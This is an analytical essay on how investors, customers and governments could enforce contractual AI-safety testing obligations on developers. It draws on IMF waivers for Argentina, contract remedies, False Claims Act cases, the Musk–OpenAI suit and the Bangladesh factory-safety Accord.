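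In 2023 a severe drought cut Argentina's farm exports, the government departed from its agreed policies, and the country missed its mid-year targets. The IMF's board granted waivers in August and released $7.5 billion. In January 2024 it excused further misses and paid $4.7 billion to the new government of Javier Milei, which had already devalued the peso and begun to cut spending.

The IMF agreed a third programme with Argentina in April 2025, worth $20 billion, and paid $12 billion at once. By July Argentina had missed its target for foreign reserves and received another waiver. In October, shortly before the country's congressional elections, the US Treasury bought pesos and provided a $20 billion currency swap, which let Argentina borrow dollars from the United States. Trump said the United States would not be so generous if Milei's side lost. By January 2026 Argentina had repaid what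 it borrowed through the swap.

Argentina's target for this year's primary surplus, the budget balance before interest payments, was lowered from 2.2% of output to 1.4% (Morales, *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target*, 2026). On a visit to Buenos Aires in July, Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, endorsed Milei's programme although the country had still missed one of its fiscal targets (MercoPress, *IMF chief says Argentina is in “a strong position”*, 2026). In September the government would not rule out asking for a waiver for a missed target (Perfil, *El Gobierno no descarta pedir un waiver*, 2026).

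IMF staff agreed in late October to complete the third review of Argentina's programme. They praised a primary surplus of 1.4% and nearly $16 billion of reserve purchases, according to 24EcoNews' *IMF approves Argentina disbursement as political doubts eclipse macro gains* (2026). Despite that headline, the board had not yet approved the payment of about $900 million as of 4 December. It was due to decide mid-month, while Argentina faced pressure on the peso and upcoming debt payments (Política Argentina's *El FMI definirá en diciembre si libera otros u$s900 millones* (2026)).

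Argentina owes the IMF more than $50 billion, roughly a third of the IMF's outstanding loans. The $900 million instalment is less than 2% of that debt. If the IMF withheld the instalment to enforce a condition and Argentina defaulted as a result, the IMF would have put the whole debt at risk.

The size of Argentina's debt may explain the IMF's waivers better than friendship with Washington does. A left-leaning government with no special ties to Washington received waivers in August 2023, and Milei, a close ally of Trump, has received them too. American support probably mattered more for the size of the 2018 loan and the US Treasury's help in 2025 than for the waivers.

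### The case for leniency

Withholding loan money because a country missed a target can cause the crisis that the loan was meant to prevent. Suppose a country misses its reserves target by $1 billion and the IMF withholds a $2 billion instalment. Alarmed investors sell the currency, and the central bank spends $5 billion of its reserves defending it. The country is now at least $6 billion below its target, and the IMF is less likely to be repaid.

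A waiver can also allow for bad luck. Argentina missed its 2023 targets partly because of the drought and partly because of bad policy. A 2005 IMF review found that countries had become better at carrying out structural conditions after getting a waiver for them, which suggests that some governments needed more time. But it also found that waivers for these conditions had not become rarer. The IMF's 2026 review of its conditions proposes more realistic programmes that can adapt to shocks, which should reduce the need for waivers.

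Stone tested a common fear that suspending a loan destabilises the country. African countries without an IMF programme in good standing were no more likely to suffer a coup attempt. Their cabinet governments did fall sooner, by more than a year on the best estimate, though weak governments may also be more likely to lose their programmes. Stone did not think an ordinary change of government was a strong reason to stop enforcing conditions. The coup result is somewhat reassuring about suspensions in Africa, but it does not show whether suspending loans to Argentina would cause a financial crisis.

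A drought can hit any country, so bad luck cannot justify quicker forgiveness for countries with powerful friends. Stone found that the size of a country's IMF quota made no difference to how long its suspension lasted. This counts against defending quicker forgiveness on the grounds that a crisis in a large economy spreads to its neighbours, though that may well be true of Argentina.

### How far AI developers resemble these borrowers

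A counterparty's threat is weak if carrying it out would lose the counterparty money or damage its reputation. The IMF is in that position with Argentina, and a large investor in an AI developer would be too. If the investor withheld money because the developer had skipped an evaluation, the investor's own stake would lose value, as the government's would if it withheld money from Intel. Withholding the money would also suggest that the investor had backed the wrong company.

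The threat to withhold money also weakens as the lender pays out the loan. The IMF paid out 60% of Argentina's 2025 programme before the first review, so it had much less left to withhold when Argentina missed the first target. An investor that wanted to enforce a safety covenant would do better to hold back most of its money until the developer had completed several evaluations.

IMF lending differs from lending to an AI developer because creditors can't wind up a country and sell its assets, so the IMF has to deal with whichever government comes next. A developer's lenders have a stronger final remedy, since they could force it into bankruptcy. However, bankruptcy might be bad for safety, because the developer's most valuable assets would probably include its model weights, and the highest bidder might be less careful with them.

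A leading AI developer can also usually find other funders, so a safety covenant would probably be harder to enforce than an IMF condition. Most governments turn to the IMF because private investors will no longer lend to them on acceptable terms. Argentina still had some alternatives, and borrowed from China and Qatar in 2023 to help pay the IMF.

Two features of IMF lending would still be worth copying. An investor's payments could stop automatically when an evaluation is late and restart only after a formal decision. The parties could also publish each waiver and the reasons for it. Outsiders could then check whether the most important developers get more waivers than others, as researchers have done for the IMF's borrowers.

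## What a court would order after a breach

When a country misses a target, the IMF can stop paying it without going to court. An AI developer's counterparty may have to sue over a breach, and the court would apply rules that mostly deal with commercial losses.

Suppose an airline agrees to pay a developer $10 million, in four instalments of $2.5 million, to use the developer's models for two years. The developer promises not to release any new model until an agreed evaluator has reported on it. A year later, the developer releases one without the report. The model works well, and nobody is harmed.

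### Damages when nothing has gone wrong

The usual remedy for a breach is damages, a sum that puts the claimant where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If this developer had kept its promise, the airline would have had the same model a few weeks later, with a report. So an American court might award the airline nominal damages, often $1, to mark the breach.

The airline could argue that it paid for tested models and got an untested one. If the evaluator charges $400,000 for a report, that is a plausible value for the missing one. But a developer could easily earn more than that by releasing a few days early. The award would not reflect the risk to everyone else, because damages compensate the claimant for its own loss.

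Courts occasionally take the wrongdoer's profit instead. In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), Britain's highest court let the government take the royalties from a memoir by the spy George Blake. Blake had broken a promise of secrecy, but the book had cost the government no money. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), the US Supreme Court ordered Nebraska, which had used more river water than its agreement with Kansas allowed, to pay $3.7 million for Kansas's loss and another $1.8 million of its own gain. A court might reasonably apply this remedy to a developer that skipped a test because it expected to owe nothing, but the remedy is exceptional and the airline could not count on it.

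### A fixed sum of $50 million

The parties could avoid having to prove loss by agreeing on liquidated damages, a sum fixed in the contract, such as $50 million.

American courts generally enforce a sum that the contract sets in advance as damages if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. They refuse to enforce an unreasonably large sum, which they call a penalty. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, adds that a substantial sum is unenforceable if there has clearly been no loss. California is more generous to the claimant. Its courts consider what was reasonable when the parties signed, and in a commercial contract the side objecting to the sum must show that it was unreasonable.

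The airline might estimate that an untested model has a 2% chance of costing it $100 million in grounded flights, which is an expected loss of $2 million. Running its own test would add $400,000, for a total of $2.4 million. The $50 million sum is about 21 times that and five times the price of the whole contract, so a court would almost certainly call it a penalty. There is a good chance that a California court would enforce a sum of $2.4 million, especially if the parties had recorded how they calculated it. An AI vendor's usual liability cap of a year's fees would also limit the claim to $5 million, unless the parties had exempted the clause from the cap.

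English courts, by contrast, have since 2015 treated a sum as a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in performance. In one of the two cases that set this rule, the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available. A foundation that had funded a developer to promote safety could make a similar argument about a skipped test. An airline would find it harder to show a legitimate interest in protecting the whole public, and either would struggle to defend a $50 million sum in a $10 million contract.

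The parties can also reward testing instead of charging for a breach. The airline could pay $8 million for the service and a $2 million bonus if every release has a report. The rule against penalties generally applies only to sums that fall due on a breach, and missing a bonus is not a breach. But courts look at the substance of a deal, so they would probably treat a $60 million price with a $50 million discount for testing as a penalty.

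### Ordering the developer to wait

A court can order a party to keep its promise (specific performance) or to stop doing something (an injunction) when money would be an inadequate remedy. The airline's weak claim for damages helps its case for such an order, because a standard reason for granting one is that nobody can price the risk.

Courts are more willing to enforce a promise not to do something, such as release a model before a report arrives, because it is easy to tell whether the developer has obeyed. They are wary of ordering a company to run its business in a certain way. In 1997 Britain's highest court refused to make a supermarket stay open for the rest of its lease, partly because judges might have had to supervise the order repeatedly. Enforcing a promise to "maintain adequate safeguards" would raise the same difficulty.

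A final order may take a year or more, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. The airline would therefore ask for a temporary order. A federal judge can issue an emergency restraining order within days. It normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can then consider a preliminary injunction that lasts until trial. A judge ruled on Parler's request against Amazon in less than two weeks. If the contract requires private arbitration, some arbitration bodies can appoint an emergency arbitrator about as quickly.

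To get a preliminary injunction, the airline would have to show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. The judge would also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. Danger to outsiders counts as part of the public interest, but it would not be enough unless the airline itself was likely to suffer irreparable harm. Contracts often state that a breach will cause such harm. Some American courts give that statement considerable weight, while others want evidence.

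The claimant usually has to offer security as well, in case the judge later decides that the order was a mistake. In the earlier example of a developer with $50 billion in revenue, a 30-day delay to a major model cost about $411 million in sales. An airline with a $10 million contract is unlikely to put up that much. The judge may set a lower amount, and the parties can agree beforehand to waive security, though the agreement may not bind the judge.

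Timing matters most if the developer plans to publish the model's weights. A court can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve files that thousands of people have downloaded. If the contract required sixty days' notice of a release, the airline could ask a court to block it before the weights were published.

### Remedies that need no judge

The airline has paid $5 million and still owes $5 million. If the contract makes the evaluator's report a condition of each payment, the airline can withhold the next $2.5 million until the report arrives. It does not have to prove a loss, and the developer has to decide whether to sue.

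Termination is riskier. Without a specific right in the contract, the airline may terminate only for a serious breach, and a judge might not consider a late report on a working model serious enough. An airline that had terminated anyway would then be in breach itself and might owe the developer damages. An express right to terminate over a missing report removes most of that risk.

Money already paid is harder to recover. The contract can require repayment, but if the developer refuses, the airline has to sue or deduct the sum from what it still owes. A court could also see a demand for the full $5 million as a penalty if the airline had already used the models for a year without trouble.

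### Whether people outside the contract can sue

The people most at risk from an untested model may have no contract with the developer. They can usually enforce someone else's contract only if the law treats them as third-party beneficiaries.

Under American law, an outsider to a contract can sue over a breach only as an intended beneficiary, not an incidental one. Under the Restatement, an outsider is an intended beneficiary only if recognising their right to performance is "appropriate to effectuate the intention of the parties". An outsider who would have been better off if the developer had kept its promise cannot sue on that basis alone.

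The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this test in *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (2009). Wal-Mart's contracts with foreign suppliers included a code on pay, hours, forced labour and child labour and, under the heading "Right of Inspection", a statement that Wal-Mart would take measures such as on-site inspections to monitor compliance. Workers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua alleged that Wal-Mart knew its suppliers often broke the code. They said that only 8% of the audits in 2004 were unannounced and that Wal-Mart's inspectors were under pressure to write favourable reports.

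The court dismissed the case without testing those allegations. It held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect but had not accepted a duty to do so, because the contracts set out consequences for a supplier that broke the code but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to check. The workers also argued that they could rely on the suppliers' promises about working conditions. But the suppliers had made those promises to Wal-Mart, and the workers, as outsiders to the contracts, could recover only from the suppliers. A negligence claim also failed, because Wal-Mart had never undertaken to protect the workers.

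If the airline has a right to see the developer's test results but never asks for them, people whom the model later harms probably cannot sue the airline under the contract, because it is in the same position as Wal-Mart. They might have a claim against the developer, but only if the contract showed that the parties meant them to have one. The clothing accord signed after Rana Plaza avoided this problem by making the unions parties to it.

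Government contracts are harder still for outsiders to enforce. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had signed standard agreements with the federal health department that capped the prices they charged certain clinics and hospitals. A California county that ran some of these facilities sued nine companies for overcharging. The agreements named such facilities as the recipients of the discounts, and the department's inspector general had estimated that they overpaid by $3.9 million in a single month. The Court ruled against the county because Congress had given the facilities no right to sue under the underlying statute, and they could not avoid that limit by suing on a form contract that merely repeated the statute's terms.

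*Astra* would pose the same obstacle if a government copied into its AI contracts a safety law that gave the public no right to sue. It is less clearly an obstacle where the duty appears only in the contract, as with GSA's requirement that vendors report weakened guardrails. The Court also left open whether an agency may expressly authorise outsiders to sue. The Ninth Circuit is stricter about defence contracts and presumes that outsiders are only incidental beneficiaries, according to a case summary by the law firm Severson & Werson. In that case, a box maker could not enforce a contract that it said required a defence manufacturer to use its product.

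In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term purports to benefit them, unless the parties did not intend them to be able to enforce it. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. "Anyone harmed by the model" might be enough, but commercial contracts commonly exclude the Act.

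The Act also makes it harder for the parties to agree to delete a safety term. Once an outsider has told the developer that it accepts the benefit of the term, the parties generally cannot remove its right without its consent, unless the contract says otherwise. American law has a similar rule. The airline and the developer could therefore give a safety organisation the right to enforce the testing clause as a named beneficiary, which would give it a say over later amendments.

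### When a skipped test becomes a false claim

If the customer is a federal agency instead of an airline, the developer could also be liable under the False Claims Act, which covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A private person who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, so a researcher inside the company could sue over a test that the agency didn't know was missing.

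Damages may still be small after tripling if the loss was small. If the missing report was worth $400,000 to the agency, the developer would owe $1.2 million before penalties. If the agency persuaded the court that the whole $10 million service was worthless without the report, the developer would owe $30 million.

The closest parallel to a skipped model test comes from road building. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Asphalt companies agree to pay $30 million* describes allegations that two companies in Ohio skipped required tests on their asphalt mixtures for more than a decade and submitted data copied from earlier tests instead. The companies settled in February 2026 without any finding of liability.

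Cybersecurity cases are closer to AI in subject. Honeywell Aerospace agreed in September to pay $2,042,518 over alleged failures to meet the security requirements in a Pentagon contract (Wulf, Belk and Tarosky, 2026, *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gap*). The former employee who brought the case will receive $375,823, or about 18% of the settlement, according to GRC Report. In June the Navy contractor LOGZONE settled for $507,144 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*). Government assessors had scored its security at -170 on a scale from -203 to 110.

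Raytheon and Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million in a 2025 settlement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*. Another settlement that year, for $1.75 million, included a contractor's private equity owner (Greenberg Traurig, *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors*). A contractor can be liable for false statements about its security even if nobody attacks its systems, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny*. This may help a case about an untested model that has not yet hurt anyone.

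Fina and Suzor (2025), in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, expect growth in federal AI contracts to lead to more cases about overstated capabilities and poor compliance. But none of the larger settlements and judgments that Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists for the first half of 2026 concerns AI safety.

The same review describes an April 2026 ruling that would make such a case harder. A federal appeals court held that Detroit's statement that it "agrees to comply" with transport rules was a promise about the future, so it could not support a claim of false certification. A developer's promise to test its next model is also about the future. An agency that wants this remedy should require the developer to state on each invoice that every model released since the previous invoice had its report.

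Without such a statement, the agency would have to argue that the invoice was misleading because of what it left out. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A mental health clinic had billed Medicaid for specific kinds of therapy without disclosing that many of its staff lacked the required licences. Medicaid is the public health programme for poor people. The Court held that such half-truths can be false claims, but only if the violation is material, meaning it would matter to the government's decision to pay. The Court called this standard "demanding".

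The government's response to a violation can therefore decide the case. If it pays a claim in full despite actually knowing about the violation, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material. If the developer tells the agency about the skipped test and the agency pays the next three invoices without objecting, the developer has hidden nothing and can cite the payments as evidence that the agency did not care. A contracting officer who stays silent to avoid an argument may thus ruin the Justice Department's case.

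*Escobar at Ten* (Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, 2026) finds that courts still disagree about much of this. In one case, a security company in Iraq sent invoices that listed only its guards and their hours, without mentioning that some guards had failed to meet the contract's marksmanship standard. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, let the case proceed. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, requires more specific statements, so a plain invoice for "model access" might be enough to support a claim in the Fourth Circuit but not in the Ninth.

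Many courts also ask whether the broken requirement goes to the essence of the bargain. The asphalt tests concerned the asphalt the government was buying, but an agency that bought a chatbot to summarise memos would find it harder to show that testing the developer's next model for biological weapons risks was essential to its purchase.

The law is less forgiving about the developer's state of mind. In a 2023 case about drug prices, the Supreme Court held that a defendant's state of mind depends on what it actually believed, regardless of what a reasonable person might have thought. A developer that called a new model a "minor update" to avoid a test could not rely on a clever reading of the contract if its own staff knew the update was not minor.

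A bill introduced in Minnesota in April 2026 would go further for claims on state money. It would make investors who own more than 10% of a company liable if they knew of its false claims and did not disclose them within 60 days. A large investor in an AI developer would then have its own reason to report a false statement about testing.

### Losing a right by not using it

Private counterparties can also weaken their position by not objecting to breaches. If the developer releases three models without reports and the airline never complains, the developer can argue that the airline's conduct waived the requirement. If the airline then objects to the fourth release, a judge may decide that it should first have warned the developer that it would start insisting on the clause again.

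Most commercial contracts try to prevent this with a no-waiver clause, which provides that a party does not give up a right by delaying its use. In 2017 the Texas Supreme Court enforced such a clause for a landlord who had repeatedly accepted late rent, holding that accepting late rent was not enough by itself to cancel the clause. But in 2009 an English appeals court ruled against the Post Office despite a no-waiver clause in its contract. A supplier had failed to deliver a guarantee, and the Post Office carried on with the contract for almost a year before terminating over the failure. The court held that the Post Office had chosen to continue the contract and could no longer terminate over that breach.

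The clause therefore helps the airline most with the next release. To keep its rights over the last release, the airline should promptly write to the developer, objecting to the missing report and stating which rights it reserves. It should also decide fairly soon whether to terminate. Delay also weakens a request for an injunction, because a judge will doubt that harm is urgent if the claimant waited months to mention it.

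### Elon Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk also waited too long to sue, and so lost the most prominent lawsuit over an AI developer's founding promises. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he accused Sam Altman and another executive, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations had no conditions attached. Witnesses testified about OpenAI's safety reviews, but the claims concerned charitable trust and unjust enrichment, not breach of a safety covenant.

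On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The time limits were three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment (The Free Press Journal, *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits*). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims.

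The jury answered only the questions about timing, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had owed Musk anything. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit and called the loss a technicality, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The appeal may be difficult because appeals courts rarely disturb findings of fact, and Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes the judge as finding "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's conclusion.

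The airline would have longer to sue, because the time limit for claims on a written contract is generally four years in California and six in New York and England. But the period normally starts at the breach, so a counterparty with no right to see test records might not learn of a skipped test until much of the period has passed.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Who can use it | How fast | Proof of loss needed? |
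|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | A party or an intended beneficiary | Often a year or more | Yes, for more than a nominal sum |
| The developer's profits | A party, in exceptional cases | Often a year or more | No |
| Liquidated damages | The party named in the clause | At once if the developer pays, otherwise a year or more | No, but the sum must pass the penalty rule |
| Temporary injunction | A party or an intended beneficiary | Days to weeks | No, but irreparable harm must be likely |
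| Final order to perform | A party or an intended beneficiary | Often a year or more | No, but damages must be inadequate |
| Withheld instalment | The party that pays | On the next payment date | No |
| Termination | A party with the right to terminate | At once, or after a notice period | No |
| Repayment | The party that paid | Days if the developer agrees, otherwise a year or more | Not if the contract provides for it |
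| False-claims suit | The Justice Department or a whistleblower | Usually years | For triple damages, but not for penalties |

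## When counterparties enforce and when they let a breach pass

A legal remedy is useful only if somebody asks for it. The ten cases suggest that whether a counterparty enforces a contract depends less on its rights under the contract than on what it would lose by using them.

| Enforcing party | Stood to lose from a breach | Stood to lose by enforcing | How it could find out | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
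| OpenAI, when Microsoft released GPT-4 early in India | Little, as the model did no obvious harm | Its main investor and cloud supplier | The two companies shared the review board | Nothing reported |
| Amazon and Microsoft, as cloud suppliers | Their reputation with the public and staff | Less than 0.02% of yearly revenue | Public posts and journalists | Cut off Parler and part of an Israeli ministry's service |
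| Anthropic, over the Pentagon's use of Claude | Control over uses it thought dangerous | Several billion dollars of revenue | It could not see how the department used Claude | Refused to drop two restrictions |
| GSA, for civilian agencies | Reliable output | Tools its staff use | Automated tests and vendors' notices | Too early to tell |
| Businesses that buy AI | Any loss above the liability cap | Legal costs and a supplier they need | Mostly security reports | No reported action over safety |
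| Banks, after a broken loan covenant | Part of the loan | More of the loan, if the borrower failed | Quarterly accounts | Usually waived the breach, often for a price |
| Investors in covenant-lite loans | Part of the loan | The deal itself, if they insisted on tests | The borrower's accounts | Gave up the quarterly tests |
| Enel's bondholders | No money | Nothing | Enel's report, which KPMG checked | Collected more interest |
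| Commerce, over Intel's award | Factories on time | The chip production it was funding | Inspections and invoices | Withheld money, then swapped most conditions for shares |
| The IMF, over Argentina's loans | Some chance of repayment | More than $50 billion, if Argentina defaulted | Regular reviews | Granted repeated waivers |

Some of these cases are not clear breaches. Nobody has shown that the India release broke a contract, Commerce never found Intel in breach, and Anthropic was defending a restriction that the Pentagon wanted to remove. Private waivers rarely become public, so the table probably makes enforcement look more common than it is.

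### A simple calculation

Suppose a counterparty cares only about its own money. It will enforce a safety clause if:

*the loss it avoids > the cost of enforcing + the damage to its relationship with the developer + whatever the developer offers for a waiver*

Suppose, with invented figures, that an investor has a $100 billion stake in a developer that has just released a model without the evaluator's report. The breach adds a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would make the stake worthless, so the investor's expected loss is $100 million. Enforcing the clause would remove that risk but cost the investor $2 billion, or 2% of its stake, including the damage to the relationship. The investor therefore waives the breach, even if the developer offers it nothing.

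If the disaster would cost the public $10 trillion, the expected public harm is $10 billion, or 100 times the investor's expected loss. Preventing it for $2 billion would be a bargain for society, but the investor would pay the full amount and other people would get nearly all the benefit.

| What changes | Investor's gain from enforcing | Investor's cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 million | $2 billion | Waives |
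| The added risk is 2.5% | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | Enforces |
| Enforcing costs 0.05% of the stake | $100 million | $50 million | Enforces, unless the developer buys a waiver |
| The contract awards the investor $2.5 billion for a breach | $2.6 billion | $2 billion | Enforces, if a court upholds the award |
| The stake is worth $10 billion | $10 million | $200 million | Waives |
| The disaster would cost the public $100 trillion | $100 million | $2 billion | Waives |

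The size of the stake makes no difference here, because the gain and the cost change together. A worse disaster makes no difference either, because the investor can't lose more than its stake.

An investor may let a breach pass even when enforcement is cheap. In the third row, the investor would be $50 million better off if it enforced the clause. But a developer that would lose $411 million in sales from a 30-day delay, as in the earlier example, could offer $60 million for a waiver, which would leave both better off. The investor may even waive the clause without payment. If the early release raises the value of its stake by 0.2%, it gains $200 million, which is more than its expected loss from the disaster.

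Making investors legally liable for public harm would have a limited effect because they couldn't pay for the largest disasters. Liability for a fifth of the harm from a $10 trillion disaster would add $2 billion to an investor's expected loss on paper, enough to favor enforcement, but nobody could collect the $2 trillion if the disaster happened.

### How well it explains the cases

The calculation fits the banks and the IMF well, since both usually had more to lose by enforcing than by waiving. It also explains why banks short of money were harsher during the financial crisis. They wanted to lend less anyway, so they had little to lose by enforcing.

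The calculation fits the cloud suppliers badly unless it includes publicity. Amazon suspended Parler only after the attack on the Capitol, and Microsoft restricted the Israeli ministry only after the Guardian's article. In both cases, the supplier acted once doing nothing had become embarrassing. If embarrassment counts as part of the avoided loss, the calculation could explain almost any decision after the fact, though it would still predict that counterparties will enforce more often against breaches that outsiders can see.

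Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the hardest of these cases to explain by financial interest. The company kept its two restrictions on the military's use of Claude, though doing so could have cost it several billion dollars. It is hard to see how lifting them would have cost it a comparable sum. Refusing may have helped it keep staff and customers, but the simplest explanation is that its leaders cared about how the military used their model.

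The calculation also assumes that the counterparty's goals stay the same. The Commerce Department's goals changed, and after a new administration took office, it gave up most of the conditions it had put in Intel's award.

### Whether contract law should protect outsiders

Contract law mostly lets the investor ignore the $10 billion of expected public harm. Ben-Shahar, Hoffman and Hwang (2022) say the law's one overarching goal is to advance the parties' legitimate interests, with a few exceptions, such as rules against enforcing agreements that harm others.

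Hoffman and Hwang (2021), in *The Social Cost of Contract*, argue that courts have sometimes refused to enforce a contract that became much more dangerous to the public after the parties signed it. In 1916 a Connecticut fair cancelled a baby show during a polio epidemic, and the man who was to supply the babies sued. The court refused to award him damages because performing the contract would have endangered public health. Hoffman and Hwang acknowledge that courts almost always enforce contracts, even those that harm outsiders.

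The argument would mainly help a developer that wants to be careful. Suppose it has promised a customer a new model by June, and tests in May show that the model can help people make a biological weapon. The developer could cite the baby-show case to argue that it should not have to pay for delivering late. The case would not help anyone make a reluctant investor enforce a safety clause.

*Other People's Contracts* (Bagchi 2015) proposes that judges read ambiguous terms in a way that avoids harming third parties. If a covenant banned untested "major releases" and the developer called its new model a "preview", a judge following this rule would favour the reading that covered the preview. But Bagchi focuses mainly on concentrated harms to interests that the law already recognises. Hoffman and Hwang also want courts to consider risks to the general public, which suits AI better because nobody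 can identify the victims of a disaster in advance.

Both proposals depend on someone bringing a case. *Contractual Stakeholderism* (2022) proposes a duty in tort (the law of civil wrongs) to take account of people put at risk by the performance of a contract, which would give companies a reason to consider those people before anyone sues. If courts applied that duty to waivers, an investor that excused an untested release might have to compensate anyone it harmed.

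Michael Vandenbergh, an environmental law professor, is more optimistic about what contracts already do for the public. He uses "private environmental governance" to mean the standards that companies impose on each other, for example through supply contracts and loans. In a 2007 study, he found that more than half of the largest companies in eight industries set environmental requirements for their suppliers. But a requirement in a contract is not evidence that the buyer enforces it. Hoffman and Hwang cite Vandenbergh's earlier theory that companies make some of these agreements in response to government regulation, so the contracts may work partly because of that regulation.

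Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argues that contracts can address some third-party harms, though not catastrophic ones. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model can demand accuracy tests that also protect its patients. Critics reply that bystanders have no chance to negotiate a contract with the developer, so the law still has to decide who pays when a developer's carelessness injures them.

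Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care, rather than relying on contracts alone. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of the models. That would give developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny, but some victims of misuse would lose the right to sue them.

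Ball and the critics agree that contracts between a developer and its customers will not deal with catastrophes. A safety covenant might do better if someone other than the investor could enforce it.

### Moving the decision away from the investor

An independent trustee would have no stake in the developer, so it could ignore the $2 billion cost and act on the public risk. Bond investors already use trustees, but those trustees often wait for instructions and ask the investors to cover their costs before suing. A safety trustee would therefore need its own money and a clear duty to act. It might also be too strict, because it would gain nothing from a useful model and could be blamed for a dangerous one.

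The parties could also spread the right to enforce across many investors and let a small group of them use it. With American bonds, holders of 25% of the debt can usually demand early repayment after a default. In 2017 the hedge fund Aurelius used a holding of that size to challenge a property deal that the telecoms company Windstream had made two years earlier. A federal judge ruled for Aurelius in February 2019 and awarded it about $310 million, and Windstream filed for bankruptcy ten days later. Windstream accused the fund of trying to profit from credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults. A low threshold makes enforcement more likely, but it may attract investors who want the developer to fail.

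Public notice of every waiver would make excusing a breach more embarrassing, and embarrassment seems to have mattered to Amazon and Microsoft. The notice should come before the waiver takes effect, so that outsiders have time to object. It should also cover amendments, or the parties could quietly rewrite the clause instead of waiving it. Notice won't help if the developer hides the breach from everyone.

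An automatic consequence, such as Enel's higher interest rate, takes effect without anyone deciding to enforce it, but the parties can still agree to remove it from the contract unless someone else must consent.

### The Bangladesh factory-safety Accord

The clothing industry's agreement on factory safety in Bangladesh combines an independent inspector, public reports and a right for unions to enforce it. It began in 2013 and has continued to this day through several successor agreements.

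Brands had rejected a similar idea before the Rana Plaza disaster. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, Gap helped to draft a binding agreement but announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own factory monitoring instead. Rana Plaza collapsed six months later. Forty brands then signed the Accord with two global unions and eight Bangladeshi ones, and 220 brands had signed by July 2015 (International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*).

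The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) gave brands and unions equal numbers of seats on a steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The committee appointed a safety inspector but could not interfere with inspections or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The inspector had to send each report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands within two weeks, and publish it within six weeks.

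If a factory refused to make repairs, its brands had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. In return, the brands promised to negotiate prices that would let factories afford the repairs. They also paid for the inspections, in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. Either side could bring a dispute to the committee, which had 21 days to decide it, and then appeal to binding arbitration. The winner could enforce the result in the courts of the losing side's home country.

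The unions took two brands to arbitration in 2016, alleging that the brands had failed to make their suppliers fix hazards on time or to ensure that the suppliers could pay for the work (IndustriALL, *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*, 2018). In September 2017 the tribunal agreed to hear both cases but kept the brands' names confidential (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties*, 2018). Both brands settled before the hearing. The second settled in January 2018, eight days after the unions filed their reply (Covington, 2018). That $2.3 million settlement helped more than 150 factories.

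Each case took more than a year, and the law firm Covington represented the unions for free. Without that help, even a party that wanted to enforce the agreement might not have been able to afford the case. The 2021 version of the agreement added an optional faster form of arbitration, according to The Fashion Law.

*Binding Power* (Anner 2018) reports that by March 2018 the Accord had found 131,953 hazards in 1,621 factories and verified that 97,235 of the hazards (74%) had been fixed. It had barred 96 factories from selling to any of the brands. The programme cost $11 million a year, excluding repairs, or about $4.40 for each of the 2.5 million workers it covered.

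Enforcement was still far from complete. Anner counted 1,247 factories behind schedule, and most of those delays led to neither a cut-off nor an arbitration. The price American buyers paid for Bangladeshi trousers had also fallen by 13% since Rana Plaza, which made it harder for factories to pay for repairs.

Bangladesh's High Court then ordered the Accord to stop work in the country by 30 November 2018, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord achievements secured*. After several extensions, the Accord agreed in May 2019 to hand its operations to a new Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council. Factory owners, who would have to pay for repairs, would help run the council alongside brands and unions.

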